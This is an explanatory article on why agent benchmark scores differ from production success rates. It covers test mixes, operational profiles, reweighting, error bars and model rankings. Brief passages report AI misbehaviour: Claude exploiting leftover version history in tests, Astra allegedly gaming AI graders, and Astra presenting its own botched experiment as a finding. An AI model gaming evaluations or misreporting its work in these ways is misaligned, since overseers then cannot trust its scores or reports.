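# How differences between test populations and production traffic limit what agent evaluations show

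## Agent tests, test populations and production traffic

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and often talking with a user. Shops and airlines use agents for customer service, and software companies use them to write and repair code. Before a company lets an agent deal with customers, its engineers usually test it on a set of cases and report the share it completes.

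That share is an average over the cases in the collection. Customers ask for different things, in different proportions, and word their requests in ways that no test author thought of. The databases behind the agent may also be slower or messier than the ones in the test. An agent that scores 90% on the test can therefore do much worse, or better, in production.

A scenario is one test case, consisting of a task, a starting state of the environment, a real or simulated user, and a rule for judging success. The test population is the set of scenarios from which testers draw their cases, together with the frequency of each kind. Production traffic is the requests and conversations a deployed agent receives from real users, and the traffic mix is the share of each kind of task or user in it. Software-reliability engineers call the probability distribution of the demands a system receives in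 use its operational profile. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of test cases and the distribution of real use.

### One test conversation, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, is a widely used public test of customer-service agents, set in an imaginary online shop and an imaginary airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. It also has fifteen tools, most of them small programs the agent can use for tasks such as looking up or cancelling an order, and a policy document the agent must follow.

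A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer in a test conversation, following written instructions. In one of the 115 retail tasks, the simulated user (GPT-4 in the original version) plays Mei Davis. Its instructions, which the agent never sees, say that Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She must make both requests together. If the shop will grant only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

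The difficulty is that the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent has to find the order, look up the cheaper beds and chairs, work out that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell Davis both figures, and file the return. The wording of the conversation varies from run to run because the model playing Davis samples its replies at random. The tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same result. When Davis has nothing more to ask, the model playing her emits a stop signal and the conversation ends.

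A program then grades the agent by comparing the final database with the one the task's author prepared and searching the agent's messages for the two dollar amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, and the program doesn't grade the steps it took to get there.

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls one attempt at a task a trial, the full record of that attempt the transcript, the final state of the environment the outcome, and a collection of tasks a suite. If an agent says at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The score on a suite measures the model together with the software that feeds it inputs and runs its tool calls, so a company that tests one set-up and deploys another has tested a different agent from the one it deploys.

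Automatic marking can pass agents that should fail. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the policy by filing the return without asking Davis to confirm, and still pass. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. When the right response is to refuse a request, a check of the final database cannot distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing. These faults would distort scores even if the scenarios matched real use, so they are a separate problem from unrepresentative tasks.

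Sierra, the customer-service AI company whose researchers built the benchmark, released the current version, τ³-bench, in March 2026. It adds live voice tests and tests that use large collections of company documents, and it includes corrections to the existing tasks.

### Where scenarios come from

Mei Davis is an invented customer. Yao and colleagues drafted an instruction for each task, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and tightened the wording, repeating these steps until only one final state of the database was possible. They ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguity. This makes marking easy and exact, but it also limits the test population to customers whose requests have exactly one right outcome, and excludes those who would be happy with any of several. Yao and colleagues note that tuning the instructions with an agent built on one particular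 model introduced a further bias.

Anthropic advises teams to begin with the checks engineers already do by hand and, once a product is live, to go through the bug tracker and the support queue. Twenty to fifty simple tasks from real failures are enough to start with. Anthropic argues that turning users' reports into test cases keeps a suite close to actual usage. This is true of the kinds of case in the suite but not of how often each kind occurs, because a bug tracker records only the conversations that went wrong and annoyed someone enough to report them. Anthropic's guide describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe issues.

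Programs can also generate test scenarios. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a telephone company's help desk where the simulated customer also has tools, in this case a mock phone with settings to check and change. They defined fifteen groups of small faults, such as a phone left in aeroplane mode, and used a program to combine these into 2,285 tasks. They kept 114, spread evenly across three types of complaint and the number of faults in a task. They then randomly gave each task no persona, a customer at ease with the technology, or a customer with little technical knowledge. An even spread is useful for finding where agents break down, but it isn't based on what people call a phone company about, and the share of customers with little technical knowledge comes from a random draw instead of a count of callers.

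When a language model writes the tasks, nobody may have chosen the mix of tasks. Caban points out that a generator can produce too many tasks of certain types, difficulty levels or phrasings. Judges can then agree on every result even though the set as a whole measures something other than the intended skill.

Many test suites are hard on purpose. Anthropic recommends that tests of new capabilities start with a low pass rate, because a team learns little from tasks that its agent already handles. Results on a hard suite can differ greatly from results in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, gives results for two sets of real conversations. OpenAI built the first set around cases where its earlier models had not yet responded ideally, and GPT-5.5 produced disallowed output in about 18% of the harassment cases. OpenAI states that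 error rates on this set "are not representative of average production traffic." The second set was broadly representative of recent traffic, and OpenAI used it to estimate that about 0.056% of the model's responses would potentially violate the harassment policy. The two rates differ by a factor of roughly 300. OpenAI calls the method behind the second figure experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but the bias would have to be enormous to explain a gap of that size.

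One remedy is to sample test cases from production logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, picked user messages uniformly at random from past ChatGPT conversations, dropped everything that came after each one, and had a newer model write the next response. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. Uniform sampling preserves the log's mix of traffic, but the log covers only part of the traffic. The study included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. It excluded temporary chats, employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, traffic from programmers' own applications and from the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as most representative of the traffic that remained after this filtering.

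Production logs also contain records that don't come from ordinary use. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) examined the logs of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team operates, and found that 16.1% of the raw turns were of this kind. Some came from an internal test account. The rest were clicks on suggested prompts, for which the system served stored reports. These failed to complete 0.2% of the time, compared with 7.9% for reports in real traffic, so including them would have made the agent look more reliable than it was. Ren and Ahn then deliberately oversampled difficult sessions for close reading and weighted each result to restore the proportions of the full log. This method, called reweighting, counts test results more or less heavily so that the test mix matches the production mix. Users whom the agent has failed tend to leave without saying so,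 and no weighting of the recorded outcomes can correct for this. Ren and Ahn therefore refuse to count a missing outcome as a success.

Representativeness and realism are easy to confuse. A set of test scenarios is representative if each kind of case makes up the same share of the set as it does of real traffic. A single test run is realistic if nobody can tell it apart from a real one. A thousand lifelike conversations about refunds are realistic but, for most shops, unrepresentative, while a set of stilted one-line requests in the right proportions is representative but unrealistic. Realism matters partly because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

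### Calibration of an evaluation

An evaluation is calibrated if the rate it reports or predicts agrees with the rate later observed in production. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the public summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, calls this "rate calibration". Williams and colleagues take prompts from conversations with an older model, Y, and have the new model, X, respond to them. They write r(X→Y) for the share of those responses that show a given fault and r(X) for the share once X is in service, and they define calibration as how close the two are. They also track directional accuracy, a weaker property that requires only a correct forecast of whether the fault becomes more or less common.

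In machine learning, "calibration" more commonly describes a model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated in that sense if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration of an evaluation instead compares a test result with a production result, and the model need not state any confidence. An agent could accurately estimate its chance of mishandling a refund even if the company's test suite contained no refunds.

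The two meanings share a formula, which adds to the confusion. Expected calibration error usually sorts a model's answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to τ-bench by sorting tasks by difficulty and averaging the gap between an agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. Zero means that the simulated users are a perfect stand-in. The people were study participants acting out tasks from the benchmark, so even a zero would not show whether real customers bring those tasks.

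A suite of hard cases can show engineers what to fix even if its overall score does not predict how an agent will perform in production. Treating that score as a forecast can mislead, and Anthropic lists false confidence among the drawbacks of automated tests that do not match real usage.

### Three ways a test can differ from use

Test populations and production traffic differ first in which tasks occur and how often. Suppose the shop's suite consists of returns, exchanges, cancellations and changes of address in equal parts. After the holidays, most customers write about unwanted presents, and some ask a question that isn't in the suite, such as whether a gift receipt is enough.

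Simulated and real users can also behave differently within the same task. A simulated customer with a broken kettle might give the order number and every other detail in the first message and then accept a wrong answer, while a real customer might say only that the kettle is broken, have to look for the order number, and argue. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated users with people and found that the language models were more cooperative, gave information earlier and pushed back less than the people did.

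Finally, the tools and environment may behave differently in production. In the test, the stock database returns results immediately and nobody else is shopping, but in the live shop the query can time out, or another customer can buy the last office chair while Mei Davis is deciding. The test environment can also make a task too easy. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

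Each of these differences needs its own fix. Reweighting corrects the proportions of the kinds of task already in the suite, but it doesn't add missing kinds or fix an over-helpful simulated user or a database that never fails. Making the simulated user more realistic, in turn, doesn't correct the task mix.

Williams and colleagues divide their forecast errors into two parts instead of three. One comes from using old conversations in place of new ones, and the other from differences between the test and production environments. Two parts are enough for their method because a replayed conversation contains both the task and a real user's behaviour. They also found that the two errors can partly cancel, so a test figure can be close to the production figure even when the test differs from real use in both respects.

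## What a success rate measures

If a test success rate matches the production rate only because two errors cancel, the match is luck. Some would go further and argue that a success rate from an unrepresentative suite has no clear meaning. A success rate is an average, and agents are better at some kinds of task than others, so the rate depends on how much of each kind the suite contains. The people who build a suite choose those proportions for reasons such as ease of marking, and rarely by counting what users ask for. On this argument, the score is an average over a mix of tasks that exists only in the suite, so it doesn't estimate how often the agent will succeed for users.

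### How far the argument holds

The arithmetic applies to any success rate. If a share w₁ of the tasks is of one kind, w₂ of another and so on, and the agent succeeds on those kinds at rates s₁, s₂ and so on, its overall rate is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where the shares add up to 1. A production rate has the same form, except that the shares come from real traffic.

Current agents' success rates vary a lot between kinds of task. OpenAI has published figures on the coding agents its researchers use. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models and 72% of the time at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.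 On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46%. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so some of that rise could come from a change in the mix of tasks.

Even on a narrow task, a model's success rate can vary widely with the questions it is given. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another.

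In OpenAI's figures, a researcher who only monitors training runs sees a success rate near 79%, and one who only writes code for running models sees a rate near 25%. Perhaps nobody sees the average, even though it comes entirely from real use. This weakens the argument, because if a rate had no meaning unless some particular user experienced it, most production rates would be meaningless too. But a company usually does want the average over all its customers, and a test suite with the wrong proportions fails to estimate it.

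The claim that testers choose proportions for other reasons is mostly true. One example is the even spread of complaints in τ²-bench's telephone help desk. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributes such choices to the need to run tests quickly and automatically, which restricts them to clean tasks with a definite end. Designers also disagree about which population to imitate. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and they consider it a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy. Their selection is reasonable for tracking frontier models, but it makes the average a poor forecast of how well a model would work for an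 estate agent.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market as a whole. To represent the labour market, they used 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, a government database of what people in each occupation do. Many tasks within a benchmark are nearly alike, so they sampled from each benchmark until further tasks added little new coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then assigned each sampled task to the work domains and skills it involved. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

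The benchmarks were concentrated in computing and mathematics (mainly programming), a domain that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They attribute this largely to convenience, because designers favour work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check.

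Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't necessarily broaden the range of work it tests. The 12,251 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, involve 8.7% of the work domains, while the 220 tasks in OpenAI's GDPval involve 47.8%.

The mix of work in US employment differs from the traffic of any particular agent. A coding agent isn't expected to draft contracts, so a suite of programming tasks may suit it well. Wang and colleagues' findings are evidence against the claim that an agent with a high average could do most office work, but much weaker evidence against testing a coding agent on code. They also cut most of the large benchmarks to about 300 tasks each, so the shares they report are not shares of the full 72,342 tasks.

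An agent's success rates on different kinds of task can set limits on its production rate. If a suite includes every kind of task that customers bring, and the agent handles each kind as well in production as in the test, its production rate must lie between its worst and best rates for any kind. With OpenAI's four figures, that range is 25% to 79%, which is wide but still rules out a rate of 90%. If the suite lacks some of the kinds that customers bring, the production rate could fall outside this range.

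### Fixed items, similar items and production

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), by statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as if they were one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those. An unrepresentative suite can still measure these quantities, but both differ from success in production, where requests need not resemble the benchmark's items or arrive in the same proportions.

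A model samples its output at random, so it can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. An error bar for benchmark accuracy has to account only for this randomness, while one for generalized accuracy must also account for the choice of items, since the benchmark could have included different ones.

Suppose a shop's engineers have a very large pool of test cases, half returns and half exchanges. The agent completes any return with probability 0.95 and any exchange with probability 0.55, so its generalized accuracy is 75%. The engineers draw 100 cases at random and run the agent ten times on each.

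If p is the agent's chance of success on a case, the randomness within a case has variance p(1 − p), which averages 0.1475 over the pool. The variance of p between cases is 0.04. The standard errors are then roughly

- benchmark accuracy: √(0.1475/1,000) ≈ 0.012
- generalized accuracy: √(0.04/100 + 0.1475/1,000) ≈ 0.023

The 95% interval is therefore about 2.4 percentage points either side of the score for benchmark accuracy and 4.6 points for generalized accuracy. The engineers can shrink the interval for benchmark accuracy almost to nothing by running the same 100 cases more often, but they need new cases to bring the interval for generalized accuracy below about 3.9 points.

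Suppose that 80% of the customers who write in after the holidays want an exchange. The agent's success rate in production is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 63%, probably far outside both intervals. With 10,000 cases instead of 100, the interval for generalized accuracy would shrink to about half a point either side of a score near 75%. The engineers would have a very precise estimate that was 12 points too high for their customers. The error bar measures how much the score would move if they drew new cases from the same pool. Production cases come from a different pool, and the test results don't show how different it is.

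The choice between the two accuracies can also change which model appears to be better. Keller and colleagues ran 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues show that evaluators can get narrower intervals for generalized accuracy by using a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. The method requires extra assumptions about the data, and the narrower interval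 still applies only to questions like those in the benchmark.

A change in the mix of tasks can also affect two agents with the same average success rate very differently. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails on different tasks in each run. Both might score 70%. An agent that fails on 30% of attempts regardless of the task will score about 70% on any mix. But if an agent always fails on the same 30% of tasks, customers who mostly bring those tasks will see it fail most of the time.

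NIST gives a milder example from real data. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from one question to the next than results on the logic questions did, though they were more consistent on any single question. A change in which table problems people ask could therefore move the average further than a similar change in the logic questions.

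### Finding faults and estimating their frequency

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Zhao distinguishes two purposes of testing. In debug testing, engineers look for failures so they can diagnose and remove the underlying faults, and they favour hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and ask whether the evidence supports a stated claim about how often it will fail. Most hard benchmarks are closer to debug testing.

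The classic data come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. According to Zhao, about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use on average. Engineers can observe such rare faults only because many machines run the same program. With 5,000 installations, such a fault would show up somewhere about once a year. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year for a single user. Removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2.

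Suppose the shop's testers have found 41 ways to make the agent mishandle a refund and have turned each into a scenario. Forty involve strange combinations of requests that each occur in one conversation in a million, and the other involves a question about gift receipts, which occurs in one conversation in 50. The agent fails all 41 scenarios and about 2% of real conversations. Fixing the 40 rare faults would raise the suite score from 0% to 98%, but customers would notice no difference because the agent would still fail about 2% of the time. Fixing only the gift receipt fault would prevent nearly all the real failures, yet raise the score to only 2%.

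The testers kept these scenarios because the agent failed them, so the score partly depends on how hard and how cleverly they searched. A better search would lower the score even if the agent stayed the same. The suite also gives a poor estimate of how often customers run into failures, because it counts each fault once, however often customers trigger it.

Reweighting can sometimes let the same tests serve both purposes, provided the engineers know how often each case occurs in use and the suite includes every case. A hard benchmark could in principle support an acceptance decision if its designers linked it to real use in this way. Zhao's paper is a research agenda that deals mainly with language-model services, and nobody has yet tested the whole approach on a deployed service. Zhao notes that for agents, the operational profile would have to include the state of the environment, the available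 tools and the agent's permissions, all of which are harder to count than kinds of question.

### Whether rankings survive

People often use benchmarks to choose between agents, which may not require absolute success rates. An agent that beats another in the test may also beat it in production, even if both do much worse there. This is the strongest argument that unrepresentative scores still have meaning.

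The choice of test cases can change systems' success rates a lot while barely changing how they rank. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers had for years ranked classifiers on the same test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the classifiers barely changed, and gains on the old photographs came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. The researchers also made an easier set from the same pool of candidate photographs by keeping those whose labels human annotators had endorsed most consistently. The classifiers did a little better on that set than on the original, which shows that their accuracy depended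 heavily on which photographs the researchers kept.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, recently corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the main tiers of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on the news aggregator backlist.

In both cases the old and new items tested the same skill, which probably explains much of the stability. If agent A succeeds on the different kinds of task at rates a₁, a₂ and so on, and agent B at rates b₁, b₂ and so on, A's lead over B is

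w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

If agent A is better than agent B at every kind of task, it has the higher overall success rate on any mix of tasks, although the size of its lead depends on the mix. If each agent is better at some kinds of task, the mix also determines which one has the higher overall rate.

Today's leading models have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On software-engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A software company that followed the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering. Similarly, Kan and colleagues rank the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark but call it bad at software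 engineering.

The software around the models can also change how they rank. On ShellBench, a test of everyday personal tasks involving emails, calendars and bills, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 when both ran in an agent environment called Pi, but lost to it when both ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports these results, citing a TechCrunch article. The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of environment, so rankings between models with very different scores may well stay the same across environments.

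In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) defend a more modest version of the reply. They reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work and expect progress on them to accompany progress in real usefulness. They add that a high score would not mean a model could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Their view is plausible for comparisons across years, where the differences are large, but it is less help to someone choosing between two models released in the same month.

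### Two models that tied on an index

Epoch AI has compared models on its own work as well as on benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the output by the criteria they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

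A month later, Hong (2026) published results for the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on the work tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Anyone relying on the index would have expected similar scores.

The grading differed as well as the mix of tasks. Epoch graded the work by hand, while most benchmarks rely on marking by a program or another model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, Astra's scores would be inflated on tests marked by models but not on those marked by people.

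The tasks were also more open-ended than those in most benchmarks. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models under test so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A model can't make that mistake on a benchmark with a fixed set-up and a known answer.

The gap between Fable and Astra also depends on the scoring rule. Their averages are 17 points apart when scored by the share of marking criteria met. None of the six models Hong tested met the employee standard on any task, so if Epoch had counted only tasks that met it, Fable and Astra would both have scored zero.

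The October round was also small, with 11 tasks according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 30 points from task to task. The average difference over 11 tasks would then have a standard error of about 9 points, and a gap of 17 points could just barely be due to chance. Even a careful comparison on 11 tasks leaves considerable room for chance.

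Epoch's tasks are not a random sample of its work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The averages therefore leave out some of the work that models already do well. The comparison is good evidence that models with equal index scores can perform differently on a particular employer's work, but it can't separate the effect of the task mix from those of grading, scoring and chance.

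### Uses that don't depend on the mix

Engineers can still use an unrepresentative suite to catch regressions, meaning tasks that an earlier version of the agent handled and a new one does not. An engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions and reruns the same 100 cases is asking only about those cases, so the narrower error bar for benchmark accuracy is the right one. In the shop example, each version's score has a standard error of 1.2 points and the difference between two versions has one of about 1.7, so a fall of four points is unlikely to be chance. The engineer still can't tell how many customers the fall will affect, and won't notice faults in kinds of task that the suite leaves out. It is useful to keep tasks that the agent has mastered in a regression suite, because a new version might break them. Epoch's decision to drop the chart task makes sense for tracking progress but would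 be a mistake in a regression suite.

Debug testing doesn't need to match the proportions of tasks in production traffic either, because one failed run is enough to reveal a fault, however rare. Similarly, one genuine success proves that an agent can do a task under the conditions of the test. When evaluators want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, one such success may be enough.

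Separate rates for each kind of task are also more useful than a combined score. The shop's rates of 95% for returns and 55% for exchanges don't depend on how many of each the engineers put in the suite, and once the shop knows how often its customers ask for each, it can weight the two rates to match.

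## How the traffic mix changes a success rate

An engineer who knows an agent's success rate on each kind of request can work out its overall rate for any mix of traffic. If every request belongs to exactly one class k, with share wₖ and success rate sₖ, the weighted sum is

R = Σₖ wₖsₖ

The sum gives a wrong answer only if the engineer puts in the wrong shares or the wrong rates.

This list of shares is called an operational profile. In Musa's method, an operation is a major task that a system carries out from start to finish, and the profile lists every operation with its probability. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives examples of operations from a telephone product called Fone Follower, such as entering a phone number or processing a fax call. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traces the concept to a 1987 textbook he wrote with two colleagues. The aim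 was to make tests imitate real use and reliability figures reflect it. His 1993 article in *IEEE Software* is now the usual reference.

According to StickyMinds, finding the probabilities usually isn't difficult, because more usage data exists than engineers new to the method realize. The probabilities are harder to find for agents. A telephone system can count its fax calls, but customers don't label their messages as billing disputes, so somebody has to sort the messages into classes first.

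A conversation can also change class partway through. A background paper from the US National Academies describes a finer kind of profile, which lists the states a system can be in during use and the probability of moving from each state to the next. Such a profile could represent a customer who asks where a parcel is and then demands a refund.

### Two agents and four kinds of request

Suppose a shop is choosing between two customer-service agents. Its test suite is mostly simple questions about orders, but its customers raise more billing disputes and send more messages with several requests.

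| Class of request | Share of test | Share of production | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 50% | 20% | 98% | 90% |
| Returns | 30% | 30% | 90% | 88% |
| Billing disputes | 15% | 30% | 60% | 72% |
| Several requests at once | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The overall rates are

- agent A in the test: 0.50 × 98 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.0%
- agent B in the test: 0.50 × 90 + 0.30 × 88 + 0.15 × 72 + 0.05 × 60 = 85.2%
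- agent A in production: 0.20 × 98 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 72.6%
- agent B in production: 0.20 × 90 + 0.30 × 88 + 0.30 × 72 + 0.20 × 60 = 78.0%

Agent A scores 1.8 points higher than agent B in the test but 5.4 points lower in production, although each agent's success rate within each class is the same in both. Compared with the test, 30% of production traffic has moved from order status to the two hardest classes, half to each. Agent A succeeds on 98% of order-status questions but averages 50% in the two hardest classes, so this shift lowers its overall success rate by 0.30 × 48 = 14.4 points. Agent B's rates are 90% and 66%, so its overall rate falls by half as much, 7.2 points.

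If the mix moves a quarter of the way from the test shares to the production shares, the agents tie at 83.4%, and their ranking changes beyond that point.

An engineer who doesn't yet know the production mix can use the same arithmetic to limit how much the overall rate could change. If a share d of the traffic moves between classes, the overall rate can change by at most d times the gap between the agent's success rates on its best and worst classes. With d = 0.30, that is 17.4 points for agent A and 9 for agent B. An agent whose rates were all within five points of each other could lose at most 1.5 points.

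The mix also affects which failures matter most. Messages with several requests account for 23% of agent A's failures in the test and 44% in production. An engineer who set priorities by counting failures in the test would put too little work into handling those messages.

### One agent at different companies

Suppose a parcel company and a subscription business are considering the same two agents, and each agent's success rate on each class of message is the same at both companies. At the parcel company, 80% of messages are about order status, 10% are about returns, 5% are billing disputes, and 5% contain several requests. Agent A would succeed 92.4% of the time there and agent B 87.4%. At the subscription business, 60% of messages are billing disputes, 20% contain several requests, 10% are about order status, and 10% are about returns. Agent A would succeed 62.8% of the time there and agent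 B 73.0%. The parcel company should therefore choose A and the subscription business B. A single published score for either agent would be wrong for at least one of the companies.

Users of the same agent also see different success rates when they give it different tasks, as OpenAI's researchers do. Zhao adds that users may disagree about what counts as a failure. A customer who only wants a human to take over may be happy when the agent gives up, while another would call that a failure. In that case, both the sₖ and the shares differ between users.

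### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces HIP-LLM, a statistical method that applies the weighted sum at two levels. A model's rate in a domain is the weighted average of its rates in the subdomains, and its overall rate is the weighted average of its domain rates. The experiments cover two domains, coding and reasoning, each with two subdomains and one public benchmark per subdomain.

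The method is Bayesian, so the assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing what they believed before the test, and updates it with the results. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior, so a model's results on basic Python problems also shift the estimate for data-science problems. The two domains have separate priors, so coding results don't change the estimate for reasoning.

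Assessors can rarely justify one exact prior, so HIP-LLM lets them use a set of priors. In a simplified example, an agent has settled six of ten billing disputes in a test. The engineers think their earlier experience is worth about four more cases, but they don't know whether the agent would have settled two of those or all four. Their estimate of its success rate therefore lies between 8/14 and 10/14, or 57% and 71%. If the agent had settled 60 of 100 disputes, the range would be only about 60% to 62%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this approach to full distributions and call the resulting range an envelope.

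They also tested how much the mix matters. The two reasoning benchmarks are BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. The 90.9% and 55.2% that Zhao cites for GPT-4o are its scores on BoolQ and RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The researchers then set the share of RACE-H questions to 10%, 51.7% and 90% and changed nothing else. Applying those shares to the raw scores gives success rates of about 87%, 72% and 59% for GPT-4o, and about 89%, 87% and 85% for Sonnet. The gap between the two models grows from about 2 points on the first mix to 26 on the last.

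GPT-4o's RACE-H score of 55.2% may be an error. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82%, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues contradict the lower score when they discuss their fitted curves, ranking GPT-4o second of the four models on RACE-H. The weighted sum is correct either way, but the example is weak evidence that GPT-4o's performance was so uneven.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so their mixes were illustrative. They set the default shares in proportion to the number of questions in each benchmark, and they warn against using such shares for a real deployment.

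### Many tasks in a row

HIP-LLM also estimates the chance that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure. If every task is an independent draw from the mix, that chance is Rⁿ, where R is the success rate on a single task. A change in the mix therefore has a much larger proportional effect on this chance than on R. Agent A's chance of handling ten requests in a row is 25% on the test mix (0.87¹⁰) and 4% on the production mix (0.726¹⁰).

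Independence is a strong assumption here. At the other extreme, each customer might send only one kind of request. In production, a fifth of customers would then ask only about order status, and 82% of them would have ten successes in a row, compared with fewer than 1% of customers with billing disputes. Across all four groups, 27% of customers would have ten successes in a row, compared with 4% under independence, even though the success rate per request is 72.6% in both cases. A company that cares about repeat customers therefore needs to know which customers send which requests, as well as how common each kind is.

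Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that their method isn't meant for agents, because it assumes that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. An agent's memory and tool use can make one outcome depend on another. This dependence affects the method's error ranges and its forecasts for many tasks in a row. The weighted sum for a single request still holds if the class rates are measured under the agent's working conditions.

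### How much a wrong mix matters

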